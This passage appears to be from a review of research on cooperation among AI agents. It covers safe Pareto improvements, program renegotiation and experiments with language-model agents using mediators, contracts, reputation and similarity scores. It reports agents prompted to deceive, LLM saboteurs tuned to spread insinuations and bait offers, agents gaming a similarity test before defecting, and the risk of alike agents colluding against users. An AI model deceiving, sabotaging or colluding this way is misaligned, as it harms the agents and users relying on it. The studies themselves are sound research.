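They also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Token games with payments allowed safe Pareto improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because money can shift the gains from one player to the other.

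An agent may be able to protect itself from threats without the other side's agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda for work on safe Pareto improvements describes "surrogate goals", in which an agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor values slightly more than the original one. For example, the successor might care slightly more about keeping a worthless digital token than about protecting its principal's data. A blackmailer would then threaten the token, and the principal would lose nothing of value if the blackmailer carried out the threat.

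Even if the agents ignore the lower cost of a clash, their principals may not. A principal that knows a clash will go to arbitration might build a more aggressive agent in the first place, much as an insured driver might take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions meant to rule this out:

- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had refused the agreement.
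- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would refuse.

An agent that always demands 60% of a resource satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have chosen to demand only 50% had it expected no agreement. Researchers have not settled which condition the other side should require.

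There may also be several safe Pareto improvements to choose from. Two countries that want to replace a war with a lottery could base the odds on each side's chance of winning, or toss a fair coin. The stronger country would prefer the first lottery and the weaker one the second. If each insists on its favourite, they may still go to war.

### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution to the problem of choosing an improvement. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals and can choose from three slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

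Suppose each principal thinks the other's program will probably demand its favourite slot but give way to a program that never yields. Each then does best by submitting a program that never yields. One program insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, and both principals get 0.

The proposed programs make such demands but can renegotiate when the demands clash:

1. Each program contains a default program, which makes its usual demands.
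2. The programs work out what their defaults would do against each other.
3. Each lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all of which must be at least as good for both sides. The list may depend on the other program.
4. If the lists overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an efficient outcome from the overlap. If not, they follow their defaults.

The guarantee depends on what each program adds to its list. Suppose A would otherwise get 0. It adds every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 1, from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The programs can use lotteries to reach the points in between. B adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). If the lists have no other outcome in common, the programs settle on (1, 1). A can still get 3 if B accepts (3, 1), because that outcome is on A's list.

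A has a reason not to list more outcomes. If it also listed a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each agent, B could remove (3, 1) from its own list and get 2 instead of 1, leaving A with 2 when it might have had 3. A's list also has to depend on the other agent's program, because an offer that prevents a clash with a program that concedes little could replace a better deal with a more flexible program.

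In general, each player is guaranteed at least what it would get under its least preferred efficient deal. The programs must use the same rule to pick from the overlap, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to disagree about which rule to use, since a program can offset any bias in the rule by changing its list.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates the result with two nations dividing territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. Each nation is guaranteed at least 0, which is what it would get by giving up the whole territory. This rules out war but does not ensure that either nation gains anything. In the machine example, A is guaranteed 2 because B can use at most eight hours, while B is guaranteed nothing.

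The proof needs strong assumptions, although the players don't have to agree on what is fair or predict each other correctly. They must know one another's payoffs, submit their programs independently, and be able to read every program perfectly. When two programs are equally good for a player, it must choose the one with the longer list. Each player must also be certain that adding the extra outcomes will not make the other side bargain harder.

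This last assumption is the most questionable. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend it by arguing that A's additions never give B a way to gain at A's expense. But a guaranteed fallback also makes it safer for B to insist on its favourite slot. Suppose each principal can build an assistant that insists or one that is flexible, and two flexible assistants toss a coin between slots 1 and 2. In one equilibrium without a fallback, each principal chooses an insistent assistant half the time and averages 1.5. With a fallback of 1, insisting is the better choice unless the other assistant is certain to insist, in which case both choices do equally well. If both principals choose insistent assistants, each gets 1, so the fallback removes the worst outcome but lowers the average from 1.5 to 1.

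The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three inventors of the renegotiation programs worked, now says that the version with lists needs reworking because its unconditional fallback invites exploitation. A might fix this by offering the fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against programs that offer it. But A would then have to verify what B's program would have done in a situation that never arose. The fix may also fail if B sets its demands using only rough information, such as whether A's program renegotiates at all.

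### Reading a real agent

Most current AI agents are built on language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. A rival can't read those weights like a short program or use them to prove that the model will cooperate. Simulation is more practical because it only requires running the model. But a company would have to let a rival run its agent, and an agent that could check the date or contact an outside server might be able to tell a simulation from the real negotiation.

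Alternatively, the language model can write a short program that acts in its place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that people can inspect and test such a program, and in some cases formally verify it, even though the model that wrote it remains opaque. This works only for decisions that fit into readable code. If the program calls the model to make a decision, reading the program reveals little about what that decision will be. The other side also needs proof, such as an attestation from sealed hardware, that the program it has read is the one that will run.

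Some existing arrangements need less transparency because only the commitment is public, not the reasoning of the people who wrote it. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention blockchain contracts that take effect only if other contracts have certain terms, and climate laws that would bind one country only if other countries passed matching laws.

### Language models in open-source games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can read strategic code and write programs for these games. Their reading test, SPARC, uses 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma programs from a public library. The model must predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the right answer. To check that models weren't relying on descriptive names, they also removed the comments and class names, and in a harder version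 scrambled every name in the code.

| Model and prompt | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2, asked to reason step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, asked to reason step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, asked for an immediate answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

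The best models lost only a few points when the names were scrambled, so they were mostly following the code's logic. But they still misjudged about one program in eight, and they had more trouble classifying programs that used randomness, which is a concern for the simulating program described earlier. The question was also fairly easy, since the opponent always cooperated. It did not test whether a model could spot a program written to exploit agents that read it. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

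In the second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each program could read the other while playing, and the agents saw their opponent's previous program before writing the next one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three goals: to earn as much as possible, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

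Whichever of the three goals an agent had, it generally earned the most against cooperative opponents. The other agents exploited the cooperative ones, whose losses were moderate, to some extent, but agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o classified the programs' strategies and labeled only 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage as ignoring the opponent's previous program.

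However, the programs analysed each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs like tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Those programs could cooperate without reading any code because each stage had ten rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether language models would find the kind of cooperation that Tennenholtz described, in which agents act only once and can cooperate only because they read each other's code. In an earlier experiment (Hutter, 2020), agents that learned by trial and error and could see each other's strategies did not learn to cooperate.

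Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the coin game, agents that maximised their earnings took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on its starting mix. These results come from one model given different instructions, in two-player games where every agent could see all of its opponent's code.

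None of these experiments required agreement on a safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make commitments that would rule out such agreements. Its researchers have only informal experience to go on so far, but they report that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with a lot of background material.

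## Experiments with language-model agents

Most of the methods described so far can support cooperation in theory, but they also allow equilibria in which nobody cooperates. Only experiments can show which outcome language models will reach. Tewolde and colleagues ran what they believe is the first comparison of several such methods using the same agents. They tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. They instructed each agent to maximise its own points, and every possible group played each game three times. Most of the developers have since released stronger models.

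### Four dilemmas

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the data-sharing example. The other three also reward defection:

- Traveller's dilemma: two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both agents get that amount. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Both would like to get 5 each, but each gains by undercutting the other until both name 2.
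- Public goods game: three agents each have 1 and decide whether to put it into a fund, which grows by half before they share it equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contribution of 1 returns only ½ to the agent that made it.
- Trust game: A has already lent B 1 and can lend it another 4. B's business quadruples the money, and B decides, without knowing A's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. If A lends and B shares, each gets 10. But B always earns more by keeping everything, so A doesn't lend more, and each gets 4.

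Tewolde and colleagues converted the payoffs to a scale on which 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates fully. Without any mechanism, the models averaged 0.072. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated often.

### Repetition and reputation

Two of the mechanisms, mediation and contracts, work as described earlier. The other two, repetition and reputation, rely on the agents' past conduct.

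Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. They must not know which round is the last, or they would defect in it, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Suppose also that each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 3, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

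2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

or δ ≥ ½. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which makes cooperation worth 10 and defection worth 7. They showed the models the last three rounds. Instead of ending games at random, which would have made the results noisier, they always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight.

With reputation, an agent meets a randomly chosen partner each round and can see how that partner has behaved. A defector may then lose the cooperation of agents it has never met. But an agent's own record doesn't always show whether it defected to exploit a cooperator or to punish another defector. In the simpler version of the experiment, the models saw only the partner's recent games. In the fuller version, they also saw how that partner's opponents had behaved in earlier games, which helps to tell punishment from exploitation.

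### One theorem, very different results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can overcome these dilemmas. Mediators were already known to support any outcome that is better for every agent than some Nash equilibrium, and the same is true of contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation. In each case, the equilibrium does not rely on empty threats. For repetition and reputation, the result requires a high enough δ.

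The proofs share the idea that agents do their part of the better outcome as long as everyone else does, and otherwise return to the original equilibrium. In the proof for contracts, each agent that does its part collects a large payment from every other agent. If all of them do their parts, the payments cancel out. An agent that doesn't do its part pays the others and receives nothing.

The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, such as one in which everyone defects. It also gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another, yet the models' scores differed widely:

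| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, simpler version | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
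| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Nearly all of the lead that contracts had over mediation came from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms scored within 0.05 of each other.

Reputation did worst, and the extra information made it less effective. The models almost always defected against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record did little to help an agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 in the simpler version lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. That could explain why more information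 didn't help, but not why a higher δ reduced cooperation.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users moving to more successful models. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and its share grows or shrinks over 1,000 steps according to its payoffs against the current mix. This selection removes the agents that cooperate when there is no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removes the agents that use the mechanism badly, and cooperation becomes almost complete. There are no such figures for reputation because payoffs there depend on the whole population, not on a single match-up.

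This is encouraging, but the simulation only reuses payoffs that six fixed models had already earned, so a developer cannot respond to a mechanism by building an agent that exploits it.

### How the models designed mediators and contracts

The models had to write the mediators and contracts themselves. For a mediator, a model chose one action for each possible number of delegating agents. For a contract, it chose how much an agent would pay or receive for each action. All the agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decided whether to accept the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

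A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only if both agents delegate to it. A mediator that also cooperates when only one agent delegates is useless, because delegating to it is the same as cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80% and 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, which was harder, Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%.

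A bad proposal often did no harm, because a group needs only one good proposal and the models could usually recognise it. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Agents then signed the winning contract at even higher rates, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Mediation therefore scored lower than contracts at first, but did equally well once selection had removed the weaker models.

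Contracts also moved payoffs between agents. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed, although the margin of error was wide. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A principal therefore cannot judge its own agent by how well the group does.

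### The stag hunt

The ranking of the mechanisms almost reversed when the same models played a stag hunt. The models averaged 3.67 out of a possible 5 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.89 with the fuller version of reputation, and 4.96 with the simpler version.

A likely reason is that an agent in a stag hunt needs only reassurance that its partner will cooperate. If its partner has hunted the stag before and will probably do so again, the agent does best by joining in. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence makes defection more profitable, so the agent also needs a reason not to take advantage of its partner.

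GPT-4o and Qwen each averaged about 3.5 under contracts, close to their results without a mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models, which would also be a problem in more complex dilemmas.

### A market with saboteurs

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a wider set of mechanisms in a simulated market that ran for 200 rounds. All 18 agents used DeepSeek-V3 and were prompted to care only about their own payoffs.

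Each agent can make one of three goods. Its payoff falls by 1 for every unit it makes and rises by 3 for every unit it consumes of either of the other two. If it makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each other good, its payoff rises by 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. There is no money, and a fifth of an agent's stock spoils each round. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back. Agents trade only with seven to nine neighbours. They remember how their partners have behaved, and can send private and public messages.

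Saboteurs that always defect joined the market in three waves. Four arrived in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151, when they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table shows the average payoff of the honest agents:

| What the market added to messages | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
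| Automated regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The agents proposed and voted on designs for the mediator before trading began. If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, neither could defect. The mediator handled 57.8% of trades this way, and none of the remaining trades ended in defection. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of using the mediator discouraged defection even when agents dealt directly.

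Ng and Shen's explanation for the poor result of costly punishment is less convincing. An agent could spend 1 to reduce another's payoff by 3, and they say that agents left this expense to others. But if nobody had punished anyone, payoffs should have stayed close to those in the market with only messages. Instead, payoffs were about 40% lower, even in the first 50 rounds, when there were no saboteurs to punish.

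### Why contracts ranked first in one study and fifth in the other

Contracts could add much less in the market than in the one-shot dilemmas, where the models hardly cooperated at all without a mechanism. The traders met the same neighbours for 200 rounds and remembered who had cheated them, so they already had the benefits of repetition. An honest agent that expects its partner to deliver gains little from a contract.

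The market's contracts were also more cumbersome. In the one-shot games, a group adopted one contract and each agent signed it once, whereas in the market two agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out a separate contract for each deal. Agents created 4,817 contracts, of which 723 were rejected and 725 expired unanswered. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages. Honest agents' payoffs fell by just 7%, so the average trade must have been worth much more with contracts.

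Enforcement was also weaker than in the one-shot games, where the models could set payments as high as they liked and the experiment collected them automatically. The market fixed the penalty for breach at 6, twice the value of one unit to its consumer. That may deter an agent from withholding one unit, but not from withholding five, which it could trade for goods worth 15. Agents breached 21.3% of the contracts that came due (708 of 3,330). Ng and Shen do not separate breaches by saboteurs from breaches by honest agents. But sabotage can't be the main reason contracts ranked low, because they were already behind in the first 50 rounds.

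Mediation, by contrast, took only one extra action and was free to use. The instructions also encouraged it: "Delegation is your strongest tool against defection." An agent that delegates may therefore be following its prompt rather than working out that delegation would benefit it.

### How much sabotage the mediator withstood

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple saboteurs with ones that used DeepSeek-V3 to write messages, and tried six versions of the saboteurs' prompt in search of the most damaging one. They compared each version with the 1,556 that honest agents had earned under mediation against the simple saboteurs:

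| Version of the attack | Honest agents' payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic instructions to do harm | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| 2. General false claims | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| 3. False claims tied to real trades | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| 4. Attacks on the best-connected agents | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| 5. Lies to both sides of a partnership | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| 6. Insinuations and bait offers | 1,350 | −13.3% |

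In the sixth version, a saboteur would mention a real trade between two honest agents and suggest a bad motive, such as that one was saving its best deals for someone else. The other agent could confirm the trade but could not check the motive. The saboteurs also made attractive offers and later defected on them. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The mediator could guarantee any trade that two agents brought to it but could not restore their willingness to trade.

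Ng and Shen conclude that mediation is robust because honest agents' payoffs stayed positive under every attack. The evidence for this is thin, since they ran each condition and each attack only once and could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The first attack raised payoffs by slightly more than the strongest one lowered them. Ng and Shen attribute the increase to the saboteurs acting as extra trading partners, but chance could explain part of either change.

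Their definition of robustness also requires a comparison with an unmediated market under the same attack, but they do not report one. They also did not try the improved attacks on any other mechanism. Under the strongest attack, mediation yielded 1,350, almost exactly what freedom to change partners yielded against simple saboteurs.

In both studies, the mediator was software that always applied the announced rule, could not be bribed and had no interest in the outcome. The saboteurs had instructions to push for a mediator design that would expose honest agents, but the vote took place 50 rounds before the first saboteur arrived. The results therefore show how agents use a trustworthy mediator, but not whether they would notice an untrustworthy one. A simple test would be to tell agents in the prisoner's dilemma how likely the mediator is to betray them. They should stop delegating when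 that probability exceeds ½.

In real markets, agents must first find someone to trade with, which creates other openings for manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation that includes this search. Customers' agents look for businesses, question the businesses' agents, sometimes negotiate, and then buy. Its designers use invented customers and businesses to measure how much each side gains and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

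### Scores for similarity

A third party can also influence agents by telling them how alike they are. If agent A believes that agent B will probably make the same choice as A, evidential decision theory may recommend cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before they played.

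Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, but only 70% of the time, and it never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs rather than the group's, so the cooperators seem to have thought cooperation was in their own interest.

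Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to describe this reasoning. Suppose both agents plan to play the same strategy. An agent that considers switching assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep to the plan. The plan is an equilibrium if neither agent expects to gain by switching. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects

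1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b

If an agent believes the other will copy its switch with probability b, switching from mutual cooperation to defection has an expected payoff of b + 3(1 − b). This is no more than the 2 it already has if b is at least ½. Switching from mutual defection to cooperation has an expected payoff of 2b, which is more than the current 1 if b is above ½. Above that threshold, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium. The threshold depends on what an agent expects the other to do when it does not copy. A few models' calculations had the other agent do the opposite in that case. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting b + 3(1 − b), so cooperating is better only if b is above ¾.

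This calculation is reliable only if the score matches the probability that both agents will make the same choice in the game. Two agents can agree on 80% of moral questions without having an 80% chance of making the same choice. When Kundu and colleagues told the models where a score came from, the models responded in much the same way to scores from tests of moral reasoning, general knowledge and everyday interests. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude even responded to scores from random coin tosses and die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified these scores as noise, but still cooperated 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%.

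Kundu and colleagues also measured how similar five of the models really were, by giving them the same questions and comparing the answers. They then let the models play with those scores. The average payoff, which is 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates, depended heavily on the test:

| Source of the score | Share of matching answers | Models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult knowledge exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |
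| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The same five models almost always defected when the score came from the exam and mostly cooperated when it came from moral choices. Whoever selects the test can therefore influence whether the agents cooperate. In the last column, each model judged for itself how similar another model was to it by reading the other's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers. It usually judged the other model to be very similar, even on the exam, where their answers often differed.

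When the models saw only each other's explanations of their answers to the personality questions, the average reached 1.80, the highest possible if GPT-5.4 mini always defects and the other four always cooperate.

Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores based on moral choices and personality second among the mechanisms, between contracts and mediation. However, they compare the scores' results in the prisoner's dilemma with the other mechanisms' averages over all four dilemmas in the earlier study. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediation recovered 83% of the possible gain and repetition 77%, compared with about 72% for similarity scores. Similarity scores would therefore rank below both, although the two studies used different models.

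A similarity score could also let a principal cheat by training its agent to match other agents' answers on the test and then defect in the game. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that agents cannot verify. They add that agents that cooperate because they are alike may collude against their users.

### Bargaining over private values

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares 216 people with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with agents that use Bayesian statistics, in trading games that require little haggling. In each game, three players start with ten chips of each of two to four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90 cents, both gain when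 the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one. Each player proposes three trades, and the other two accept or reject them.

The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the highest total gain that would leave nobody worse off. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini achieved 42% to 45%. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people achieved 59%.

People and GPT-4o got these similar results in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Their partners usually accepted, but the models then lacked the chips for better trades. Prompting a model to write several proposals and choose among them made little difference.

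A Bayesian agent starts by treating all possible private values as equally likely, and assumes that the others accept any trade that immediately benefits them. Each time another agent accepts or rejects a trade, it discards the values inconsistent with that response, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. These proposals often failed because they asked for a lot, but each rejection gave the agent information for its next proposal.

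That method depends on honest responses. The Bayesian agents played only against one another, and all of them accepted any profitable trade. A rival that rejected profitable offers to seem harder to please could have misled them, just as B can gain by understating the value of a machine hour.

The language models also interacted only with models like themselves, so their partners were as generous as they were. The study therefore does not show how much a principal would lose if its accommodating agent faced an agent that pressed for every advantage.
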